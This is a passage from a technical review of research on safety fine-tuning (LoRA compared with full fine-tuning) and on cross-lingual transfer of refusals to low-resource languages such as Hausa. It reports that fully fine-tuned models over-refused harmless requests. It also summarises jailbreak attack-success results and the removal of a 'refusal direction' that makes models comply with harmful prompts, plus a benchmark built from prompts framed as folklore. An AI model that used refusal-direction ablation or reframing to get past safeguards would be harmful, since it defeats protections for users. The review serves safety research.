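| | MMLU | 75.49 | 45.18 | 73.25 | 68.79 | 75.25 |

SFT with LoRA stopped most of the attacks in every model and lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.5 points. Full fine-tuning stopped nearly all of them, but much of that advantage is illusory. Llama's MMLU score fell to 9.34%, well below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing, so it must often have failed to pick an option at all. Mou and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the fully fine-tuned models frequently refused harmless requests. When they added 12,000 ordinary examples to the SFT data, the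 fully fine-tuned Llama recovered to 63.41% on MMLU, but its ASR rose again to 15.30%, not far below where it had started.

The DPO results look worse for LoRA. Its ASR stayed above that of full fine-tuning in all four models, and for Mistral it fell only from 56.70% to 40.00%, though the fully fine-tuned Mistral is a poor comparison because DPO wrecked it. Limited adapter capacity is unlikely to be the reason, because adapters trained with SFT on the same prompts refused far more often. Mou and colleagues also found that DPO changed the weights much less than SFT did. They ran full-parameter DPO for one epoch and SFT for three. If the adapters had the same schedule, a longer DPO run might have closed part of the gap.

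Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are a harder case because safety training tends to damage their reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained two of them, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. With a rank-4 LoRA adapter, the 14B model became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and the 7B model fell about three percentage points short. Full fine-tuning clearly reduced accuracy in mathematics, science and coding. With LoRA, the 7B model kept its accuracy on three of four tests and lost a little on the fourth, while the 14B model lost a little on all four.

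They also varied the rank of the 14B model's adapter. Safety got noticeably worse as the rank rose from 4 to 64, which suggests that adapter size wasn't the limit. Rank 1, the smallest possible, was sufficient and often the best choice. An adapter on 16 middle layers out of 48 did about as well as one on all of them, or only slightly worse.

The comparison is less fair to full fine-tuning than it looks, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate (the step size of each weight update) of 0.00005 for both methods. Mou and colleagues used a rate 50 times lower for full fine-tuning and warn that a high one causes severe forgetting, so some of the damage to reasoning may come from steps that were too large. This doesn't affect the finding that a tiny adapter can make a model refuse, but the uniformity of the target behaviour does limit it. Each training answer consisted of the thought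 "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal, which is about as easy to learn as any behaviour in safety training.

### Why refusal may need few directions

It may seem odd that rank 1 is enough, since refusing well requires some grasp of chemistry, crime, medicine and much else. But the adapter doesn't have to supply any of it. At rank 1, the matrix $A$ is a single row $a^\top$ and $B$ is a single column $b$, so the adapted layer computes

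$$h = W_0x + \alpha\,(a^\top x)\,b$$

The number $a^\top x$ measures how far the incoming vector $x$ points in the direction $a$. If harmful requests differ from harmless ones along $a$, this number can be used to detect them. The layer then adds $b$, scaled by this number, to its output, and if later layers already turn $b$ into an apology, the model refuses. The model must therefore already have both a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and later layers that can produce a refusal. A chat model that already refuses some requests has both, and safety training mostly has to connect them more reliably. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier studies in which one or a few directions in a model's internal activity controlled whether it refused.

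Full fine-tuning makes a much more complicated change. To measure this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and computed the stable rank of the difference $M$. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength $\sigma_i$, its singular value. The stable rank is

$$\rho(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

$\rho$ is close to 1 if one direction dominates and 50 if 50 directions are equally strong. In most layers of the 14B model, it was between about 40 and 100. Since a rank-1 adapter made the model about equally safe, most of those directions were probably unnecessary for refusal, and some may have harmed the model's reasoning.

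Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove a limit on what an adapter can learn, in a much simpler setting where the model is a single matrix and the task is to predict some numbers. Let $\rho$ be the stable rank of the matrix that solves the new task, and $C$ the error of a model that always predicts zero. However long one trains, a rank-$r$ adapter leaves an error of at least

$$C\left(1 - \frac{r}{\rho}\right)$$

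whenever $r$ is smaller than $\rho$. For a task with $\rho = 1.2$, rank 1 might leave 17% of the error, and from rank 2 the limit disappears. For a task with $\rho = 160$, an adapter of rank 16 would leave at least 90%. If refusal is like the first task and a language like the second, the same adapter could succeed at one and fail at the other. The 160 is an invented figure, though, and a language model has hundreds of matrices that can share the work, so the formula can't tell a team which rank Hausa needs.

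A further theorem implies that an adapter with more rank than the new task needs does little harm to an old ability that is spread over many directions, as reasoning presumably is. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, because they considered following instructions a simpler ability than reasoning. As they expected, LoRA no longer gave a good balance of safety and usefulness. But LoRA worked well on Mou and colleagues' models, which were also ordinary chat models but had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the failure may be due more to the model's small size than to the effect the theorem describes. This is a warning for teams on a tight budget, which may well start from a small model.

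Mou and colleagues have their own explanation for why LoRA did so little damage. They compared the directions the safety update responds to with the eight strongest directions of the original weights. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, so they conclude that the adapter works in a separate space and doesn't interfere. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a value below 0.1 isn't far from chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a similarity of around 0.016, and the highest among 64 random pairs would be about 0.04. A weight matrix also has thousands of directions besides the top eight, and the update can interfere with any of them.

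*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* suggests otherwise. It found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, called intruder dimensions, and that these cause most of LoRA's forgetting. Scaling them down after training restored some of the model's ability to predict ordinary text and hardly hurt it on the new task. So an update can apparently do harm even when it is new to a matrix. According to the study, the harm should build up when a model is fine-tuned several times in a row. A team that trains on Hausa first and then on refusals would be doing this. Mou and colleagues saw little of this build-up when they trained Llama on three batches of jailbreaks in sequence, though all three batches taught the same behaviour in the same language. Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 18.30% to 1.50%, and its MT-Bench score only from 7.43 to 7.16.

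### A case where the adapter did worse

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) gives a direct hint that adapter size matters for safety. Li and colleagues used DPO on English text to make base models write fewer toxic continuations, then tested them in 17 languages. They updated all the weights of their two small models and used QLoRA for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In BLOOM-1.7B, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 45.6% to 6.3%. In BLOOM-7.1B, trained with QLoRA, it fell from 49.2% to 14.5%, and the other three large models ended between 20% and 23%. Li and colleagues think the weaker results with QLoRA are very likely because the adapters contain less than 2% of the weights.

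Model size and training method changed together here, so the larger models might just be harder to detoxify. Li and colleagues therefore also trained BLOOM-1.7B with QLoRA, using the same settings and number of steps as for full fine-tuning. The QLoRA version remained more toxic than the fully fine-tuned one. Since both versions were the same size, the training method must be responsible for the difference.

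That still doesn't show that the adapter was too small, because "the same settings" included the learning rate of 0.00001. According to the *LoRA Primer* by Thinking Machines, an AI company, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and people who switch to LoRA often forget to raise it. The adapter's weights may have changed too little during training. When Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned another model, mGPT, at five learning rates, lower rates left it more toxic and more fluent. The large QLoRA models fit that pattern, since they lost less fluency as well. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to another model, rose from 19.07 to 21.59 for BLOOM-7.1B's text, but from 18.56 to 25.38 for text from the fully fine-tuned BLOOM-1.7B.

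There is some evidence on the other side. Li and colleagues trained the large models for up to 20 epochs instead of 5 and stopped only when the error on held-out data no longer improved, so those adapters had more time to catch up. Detoxification may also be harder to learn than refusal. A model can refuse by starting its answer with an apology, but to continue a hateful sentence without becoming toxic, it has to produce different words throughout. Two more runs on BLOOM-1.7B, one with ten times the learning rate and one with a higher rank, could settle the matter. If only the higher rank helped, that would mean the adapter was too small.

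So far, this is weak evidence that adapter size is the problem. It also shows little about the effect of coverage, because all the training text was English and results changed with the method while the model and its coverage stayed the same.

### Fifty examples in the target language

Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA that are supposed to use a small number of weights better. If basic LoRA is what holds back low-resource languages, one of these might help. Wijewardhana, Reyes and Ranathunga (2026), in *Which LoRA?*, compared basic LoRA with four of them:

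- DoRA adjusts the size and the direction of the weights separately.
- AdaLoRA shifts the available rank to the matrices that seem to need it most.
- PiSSA starts from the strongest components of the original weights instead of random values.
- VeRA shares one pair of frozen random matrices among all layers and trains only scaling factors.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most training examples were English, and the share in the target language was 0%, 1%, 10% or 50%. The table gives F1 scores in the target language, which can be read here roughly as the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 33.

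| Language | LoRA, 0% | LoRA, 1% | LoRA, 10% | LoRA, 50% | Best variant at any share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 65.4 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 (AdaLoRA) |
| Swahili | 61.1 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 65.5 (DoRA) |
| Hindi | 72.3 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 (DoRA) |

The choice of variant made no significant difference to performance in the target languages, but VeRA preserved English less well than the others. A second set of experiments, on question answering in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, gave similar results. Rank had no consistent effect either. Averaged over the three XNLI languages, basic LoRA scored 67.9 at rank 8, 64.2 at rank 16 and 68.8 at rank 32. If the adapter were too small, scores should rise steadily with rank, so this dip and recovery looks more like noise.

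Adding more text in the language also helped the model little. About 50 examples in Urdu or Swahili raised scores by little more than the variation between training runs, and 2,500 examples left scores lower than using none. English scores stayed near 90, and Swahili scores were always more than 20 points lower. But five thousand sentence pairs are far too few to teach a model Swahili, and Wijewardhana and colleagues didn't try full fine-tuning, which might have reached the same limit.

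They also translated the internal activity at each layer of the models into words and had a program identify the language. English dominated the middle layers and became less common towards the output, with hardly any difference between the variants. The adapters appear to have taught the model a task, which it carried out with whatever Swahili it already had.

Another result for the same base model supports this reading. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (Owodunni and Kumar, 2025) reports that, before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scores 54.9% on XNLI in English and 39.2% in Swahili, barely better than guessing. Wijewardhana and colleagues measured about 90% in English and 61% in Swahili after fine-tuning on 5,000 English examples and none in Swahili. The two studies tested the model somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gain of more than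 20 points. The model evidently had more ability in Swahili than its scores showed before it learned the task in English. This is encouraging for refusals, and it also means that a low score in a language before any training can understate the model's ability in that language.

### Adding a language with an adapter

Teaching a model a language usually means continued pre-training, where the model is trained further on next-token prediction using text in that language. The adapter's size could matter much more here, because the adapter has to encode vocabulary, grammar and facts.

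*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), the standard reference, studies models trained on code and mathematics rather than on new languages. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a model with a rank-256 LoRA adapter retained more of its earlier abilities than a fully fine-tuned model, scoring 0.617 against 0.545. After training on mathematics, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.616 and 0.613. Biderman and colleagues note that the mathematical texts consisted largely of English sentences. Hausa web pages do not, so a model that learns Hausa may forget as much as one that learns code, and LoRA's advantage in retention may be larger than it was for mathematics.

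*Collaboratively adding new knowledge to an LLM* (2024) summarizes the finding that models acquire less knowledge with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. It also relays the objection that the LoRA runs in that comparison should also have trained the embeddings and the output head. The embeddings turn each token into a vector, and the output head turns the model's last vector into probabilities for the next token. Ordinary LoRA leaves both frozen. This hardly matters for a refusal in English, but a model that has rarely seen Hausa probably has poor vectors for many Hausa word pieces.

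Owodunni and Kumar added Galician, Swahili and Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time, using about 1.2 billion tokens of web text for each. Their method, LayRA, trains rank-8 adapters on the first ten layers and the last two, along with the embeddings and the output head. The rationale is that the early layers process input in the new language and the last layers generate output in it, while the middle layers work mostly in English and can stay unchanged. Full continued pre-training caused the most forgetting of previously learned languages, LoRA on all layers caused less, and LayRA caused the least. LayRA was competitive at learning the new languages, though full continued pre-training and LoRA on all layers did somewhat better.

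Owodunni and Kumar conclude that a model can learn a new language through a low-rank update, even one unrelated to the languages it knows, as long as it already handles the script. Hausa is therefore a better candidate than Amharic, since it is written in Latin letters.

But most of the weights LayRA trains are in the embeddings and output head, where its updates are not low-rank, so the result shouldn't be credited to a tiny adapter. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the embeddings and output head have roughly 525 million weights each, together about 13% of the model. A rank-8 adapter on every linear layer would have about 21 million weights, a fiftieth of that combined total.

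In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) froze Llama-3.1-8B completely and trained adapters on web text using basic LoRA and seven related methods. Most of these methods contain several small adapters and choose among them for each token. The largest runs covered 200 languages and took 72 hours each on four A100 GPUs. The models became better at predicting sentences from a translation dataset, with the largest gains in low-resource languages, but consistently worse at reading comprehension.

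That combination should worry a team whose aim is refusal. A model can get better at predicting the next Hausa token, for instance by learning common spellings and phrases, without getting better at understanding requests, which refusal depends on. Srivastava and colleagues stress that a better fit to translated text doesn't mean better translations. However, their setup was very different from what the team would use. They trained one adapter on up to 200 languages and gave low-resource languages no extra weight, so each of those made up a very small share of the training text. Owodunni and Kumar concentrated on a single language and also trained the embeddings. Either difference could explain why Owodunni and Kumar's results look better.

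In Srivastava and colleagues' search on ten languages, the smallest adapters, at rank 2, did best of all ranks up to 64, although rank 8 was better for reading comprehension. This may not mean that an adapter needs very little capacity to learn a language, because the learning rate was the same for all ranks. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, presented at ICML 2026, found that the best learning rate changes with the adapter's rank. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines explains that the usual factor $1/r$ in LoRA's formula keeps the best learning rate roughly constant across ranks. Srivastava and colleagues set $\alpha = 2r$, which cancels that factor, so the large adapters may have done worse because their training steps were too big.

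An experiment by Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, gives a rough idea of how much data exceeds the capacity of a small adapter. On a task of writing clinical notes, adapters of rank 1 and rank 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, or about 30 million tokens of answers at roughly 1,000 tokens each, while rank 8 and above kept up. Baseten has a commercial interest in fine-tuning, and writing clinical notes in English is a different task from learning a language. Still, a few thousand short refusals are well below the amount of data at which rank 4 fell behind, whereas Owodunni and Kumar used 1.2 billion tokens per language, 40 times that amount.

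The adapter's placement also matters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention layers alone, which pass information between tokens, did worse than LoRA that included the other large layers, even with the same number of trained weights. A team that gets poor results with attention-only LoRA should try it on the other large layers before concluding that LoRA is inadequate for the task.

### An adapter trained only on Hausa refusals

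A small adapter can make a model refuse, but if the model has seen little Hausa, success in that language depends on whether the detector $a^\top x$ can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If a harmful request in Hausa produces an internal vector similar to that of the same request in English, the adapter can strengthen an existing link to refusal, and rank 1 may be enough. If harmful and harmless Hausa requests produce nearly the same vectors, no direction separates them, and a higher rank won't create one.

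Training can still appear to succeed in that case. Even a model that understands almost no Hausa can usually recognise the language, and "refuse whatever is in Hausa" is a rule that also fits in a single direction. If the training data consists only of harmful requests and refusals, this rule lowers the loss just as well as understanding would. The harmful rate would fall to nearly zero, and over-refusal in Hausa would approach 100%. This is a prediction, since none of the LoRA studies above tested for it in a language that the model hardly knew. But training Mou and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models on refusals alone easily made them refuse harmless requests too, even in English.

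Adding harmless Hausa requests with ordinary answers would remove the reward for that shortcut. The team could then train on both kinds of request, tune the learning rate and compare ranks 4, 16 and 64. If the model gets better at separating harmful from harmless requests as the rank rises, the adapter was too small. If it still confuses them at every rank, but the same adapter works when trained on the English versions, the likely cause is either the model's weak Hausa or the quality of the Hausa data, and a native speaker can check the data.

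If the model's Hausa turns out to be the problem, Owodunni and Kumar's results suggest training it first on a large amount of ordinary Hausa text, with the embeddings included, and then on refusals. Whether the team can do this depends on how much Hausa text is available. Owodunni and Kumar used 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili, which was all their web collection contained, even though Swahili is one of the best-documented languages in Africa.

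## How refusal learned in English reaches other languages

The Hausa team wants to take a chat model that already refuses in English and get it to refuse in Hausa with little extra training. That requires cross-lingual transfer. Hausa and English share few words, so the transfer has to happen inside the model, where text in both languages becomes vectors.

### From a Hausa prompt to a refusal

The model turns each token of the Hausa request into a vector, and every layer then adds to it. In the first layers, the vectors mostly reflect the particular words. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) followed this process in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. A simple classifier identified a prompt's language from its vectors 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing. So the vectors contain much less information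 about the language in the middle layers, and the later layers restore it as the model prepares its answer.

Harmful and harmless requests also become distinguishable in those middle layers. The direction that separated them in English had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the corresponding direction in the Indian languages. The refusal forms in later layers, along a direction almost unrelated to the first (a cosine similarity of at most 0.10). The model therefore has to detect the harm and then turn that detection into a refusal, and either step can fail.

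Suppose that a component, like the detector $a^\top x$ in a rank-1 adapter, scores each prompt for harmfulness, and that the model refuses if the score exceeds 5.

| Prompt language | Score of a harmful request | Score of a harmless request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 1 | Refuses only the harmful one |
| Hausa, close to English | 7 | 1 | Refuses only the harmful one |
| Hausa, failure to connect | 4 | 1 | Answers both |
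| Hausa, failure to understand | 2 | 2 | Answers both |

The failures in the third and last rows look the same in the model's output. In the third row, the model represents the difference between the two requests, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. In the last row, the model doesn't represent the difference at all.

### Detoxifying 17 languages with English data

The clearest case of successful transfer is the detoxification experiment by Li and colleagues described above. They trained models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, then tested them in 17 languages with prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. Toxicity also fell across languages in Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were pre-trained mostly on English.

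Li and colleagues looked for the reason in mGPT's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Such a layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j^\top x)\,v_j$$

Each term in the sum is one neuron. The key vector $k_j$ determines which inputs activate it, $\sigma$ is an activation function that maps negative values to nearly zero, and the value vector $v_j$ is what the neuron adds to the output. A rank-1 adapter has the same structure without $\sigma$, detecting one direction and adding another.

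To find the neurons behind the toxic text, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on English comments. They then picked the 100 of the model's 196,608 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the direction the classifier had learned for toxicity. Of these 100, 36 were active when the model continued the English test prompts. These 36 were also active on toxic prompts in many languages, and their value vectors often made related words in several languages more likely at once, such as the words for "woman" in English, Russian and Dutch.

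Turning down all 36 neurons by hand, without training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that these neurons cause much of the toxic text. DPO on English data had a similar effect because it made the same neurons less active in every language.

Transfer still varied between languages. For each one, Li and colleagues took 200 toxic prompts with their English versions and measured how often a prompt's vector could be used to pick out its English version, much as the MEXA score does. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation between languages. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and had the fewest pre-training tokens of the 17 languages, which fits the coverage explanation. But the languages that improved most were Romance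 and Germanic ones, which also resemble English. With so few languages, the data can't separate the effect of coverage from that of similarity to English.

The result is only limited evidence for Hausa, because Li and colleagues tested no truly low-resource language. Their toxicity classifier, Perspective API, covers only high- and mid-resource ones. Avoiding toxic text is also a different task from refusing harmful requests. A model can stop writing toxic text by suppressing a few neurons that produce it, whatever the prompt means, but to refuse a request for a poison recipe it has to recognise a harmful aim in language that may be polite. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on English safety data alone, its rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages hardly changed.

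### A refusal direction shared by 13 languages

Refusing requests is the subject of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, ran them through chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and subtracted the average internal vectors:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

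They did this at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the direction whose removal weakened refusals most. With $\hat r$ as that direction scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any internal vector $x$ or add more of it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x + \alpha\,\hat r$$

These experiments test cause and effect because they change the model and then examine its answers. Removing the refusal direction derived from English prompts made the models stop refusing in nearly all the other languages too. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, and the models complied with around 90% or more of the harmful prompts. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The directions were also roughly parallel across languages.

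Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, was the exception. The models rarely refused in Yoruba to begin with. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, while compliance in most other languages fell to zero. A direction taken from Yoruba prompts also transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned languages", those in which a model already refuses reliably, and warn that it may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

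They attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measure this with the silhouette score, which is higher when a prompt's vector lies closer to its own group than to the other. The next table compares the score with compliance, which here means any answer that the guard model WildGuard did not label a refusal.

| Model | Compliance: English | German | Yoruba | Silhouette: English | German | Yoruba |
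|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

In Llama and Qwen, the two groups have a higher separation score in Yoruba than in German, yet the models refuse in German and not in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compact clusters in Yoruba, which raise the score even when the groups lie close together. If so, the score is a poor measure of what they want to explain. The compliance figures for Yoruba are probably also too high, because any answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even an irrelevant one.

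Adding the direction also skips the first step of the mechanism, because it pushes every prompt towards refusal whether or not the model has detected harm in it. The experiment shows that the later layers can turn one signal into refusals in many languages, but not that a harmful Hausa prompt would produce that signal.

### Less than 10% of the English signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, come to a much bleaker conclusion about Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and then wrote a second version of each that sounded natural in their own culture. For each language $\ell$, Oppong and colleagues computed the difference between average harmful and average safe vectors, $r_\ell$, and compared it with the English difference $r_{\text{en}}$:

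$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that going from safe to harmful prompts moves the vectors as far along the English direction as it does in English. At 0% they don't move along it at all, and a negative value means that they move the opposite way. These are the results for the literal translations at layer 16:

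| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retains more than 10%. The culturally adapted versions changed the figures by at most slightly more than 3 points, so unfamiliar wording isn't the main problem. The low values come mostly from the direction of the vectors rather than their length. Hausa's cosine with English in Mistral is −0.016, about what two random directions would give.

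These numbers may not measure refusal. Twi scores higher than Hausa in all three models, but the native speakers found the models' Twi especially poor. Qwen's highest score is in Twi, yet it replied to one Twi question in French, with a note that the question seemed to be in Wolof.

The choice of safe prompts is a likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took the harmful prompts from one dataset, the safe English prompts from another, and the safe prompts in the African languages from three more. The safe Twi text, for instance, came from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences. So each difference $r_\ell$ reflects harmfulness and everything else that distinguishes the datasets, such as topic, length and whether the text is a question. Those other factors vary by language, which would make the directions differ even if the model represented harm identically in every language. Wang and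 colleagues avoided this by translating the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since they didn't add or remove any direction. They estimated the probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase at about 1% on average. This is a lower bound on the probability of refusal, because a model can refuse in many other words.

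### Whether both results can hold

The two studies look less contradictory once we compare what they did:

| | Wang and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 14, of which one is clearly low-resource | Four African languages, compared with English |
| Harmful prompts behind the direction | Only those the model leaned towards refusing | All |
| Safe prompts | The same ones, translated | Different datasets for different languages |
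| Layer | The one where removal works best | 16 in every model |
| Test | Remove or add the direction and read the answers | Compare directions |

The second row matters because, before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. This is a sensible way to study how the model represents refusal, but it leaves out the failures. In Yoruba, the direction comes from the minority of harmful prompts that the model was likely to refuse. Both studies could therefore be correct. When a model refuses in a low-resource language, it may use the same direction as in English, but most harmful prompts in that language may never activate it.

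Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three new languages. The model complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction lowered these figures to 1%, 41% and 43%. Belarusian, which is close to Russian, behaved like a high-resource language, while the results for Bashkir and Tajik resembled those for Yoruba. So the English direction seems to transfer to different degrees in different languages.

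Her results also depend on the layer. At layer 30, where the English direction works best, Bashkir's own direction was unrelated to it (cosine about −0.01). The two became more similar around layers 35 to 40, while Tajik's best match with English came earlier, at layers 20 to 25. Studying a single layer can therefore miss this kind of alignment.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, which is 63% of the possible increase by her formula. Even a language in which the model almost never refuses can apparently yield part of the shared direction.

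Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) challenge the figures from Oppong and colleagues most directly, in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, and computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages. Then they scored every prompt by how far its vector pointed in that direction. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Most languages scored above 0.85, and the weakest low-resource results were still far above 0.5.

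Two of the three models were the same Llama and Qwen models that Oppong and colleagues used. A negative retained signal for Amharic means that harmful Amharic prompts score lower on average than safe ones, whereas an AUC far above 0.5 means that they usually score higher. The difference must come from the prompts, the layer or the exact direction. Aziz and colleagues found that layer 10 matters most for refusal in Llama, so layer 16 may have been the wrong layer to measure. For Qwen it was layer 15, and there the mismatch in safe prompts seems the more likely explanation. Both explanations are reasons to doubt the finding that almost no signal survives in these languages.

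### Refusal rates in four Nigerian languages

None of the experiments on refusal directions covers a commercial model, because they all require access to internal vectors. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from the outside, with 14 harmful prompts per language in English, Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. To express how much of the English behaviour is lost in a language $L$, he defines Refusal Centroid Drift (RCD) from the refusal rates $R$:

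$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{\text{English}}}$$

The name suggests a measurement of internal vectors, but it's only a ratio of refusal rates. The published values don't follow the formula, either. They match a plain subtraction of the two rates, so the correct figures are somewhat higher:

| Language | Refusal rate | Published RCD | RCD by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
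| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Faruna points out that the order matches the amount of text available in each language. But with only 14 prompts, a single answer changes the result by 7 percentage points, and each language in the table differs from the next by about one answer. The gap between English and the rest is much larger, but the prompts differed in style as well as language. The English prompts were blunt requests, such as how to prepare a poison for an assassination, while those in the other languages presented the request as folklore, history or a play. A model might well refuse fewer prompts framed that way in English too.

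The scoring could exaggerate the gap further. A program looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and also counted very short answers as refusals, so it would record a longer refusal written in Hausa as compliance. The benchmark therefore suggests that Gemini refused much less often in these languages, but we can't use it to determine how much less, or whether the model misunderstood the prompts.

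### Does the model understand what it fails to refuse?

Aziz and colleagues argue that it often does. Across their three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, even though the harmfulness scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in English or German, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. This is the same failure to connect as in the example above.

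Researchers tested the idea by adding the harmfulness direction at increasing strengths. This restored refusals in many low-resource settings, but required greater strength than in high-resource languages. Some of the weak results for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik may therefore reflect too little added strength. However, some prompts were not refused at any strength, so lower harmfulness scores don't fully explain the missing refusals.

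A model can separate harmful from harmless prompts without much understanding if the two sets are very different. The harmful prompts in this test came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from ordinary instructions, so a model could tell many of them apart by recognising one word for "bomb" or "steal". Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, set a harder test by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length in which only the harmful phrase had changed. They translated both into 17 languages, then trained a classifier on the internal vectors for each language.

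In languages such as Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, the AUC was at least 0.85, although the models answered many of the harmful prompts. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached 0.5, which is chance level, in the late layers of all three models. Two of these were the Llama and Qwen models from the other studies. So the same model can apparently recognize that a Yoruba prompt is about something dangerous but fail to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on a similar subject. A usable Hausa model needs to make that distinction, because a nurse asking about poisoning symptoms and a poisoner use many of the same words.

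*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested understanding another way, by asking models to summarise each request in one English sentence and say whether it was harmful. Models with 27 to 31 billion parameters recovered the meaning of 60.1% to 92.9% of the requests in lower-resource languages. Closed commercial models recovered it at a high rate but still accepted more harmful requests in these languages, so poor comprehension can't be the main reason for them. However, a model may understand more when it has to translate a request than when it just answers one, so a good summary shows that the model can understand the request but not that it used that understanding when answering.

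The written answers of small models are harder to interpret. Oppong and colleagues write that Mistral "clearly understands" a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods and complies. But beside the example they note that the model failed to understand one version of the question and had only limited understanding of the other. Its more compliant answer promised a buyer and then listed "1. Goods". The model seems more likely to have echoed the question than to have understood it and complied.

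### Which failure an adapter could repair

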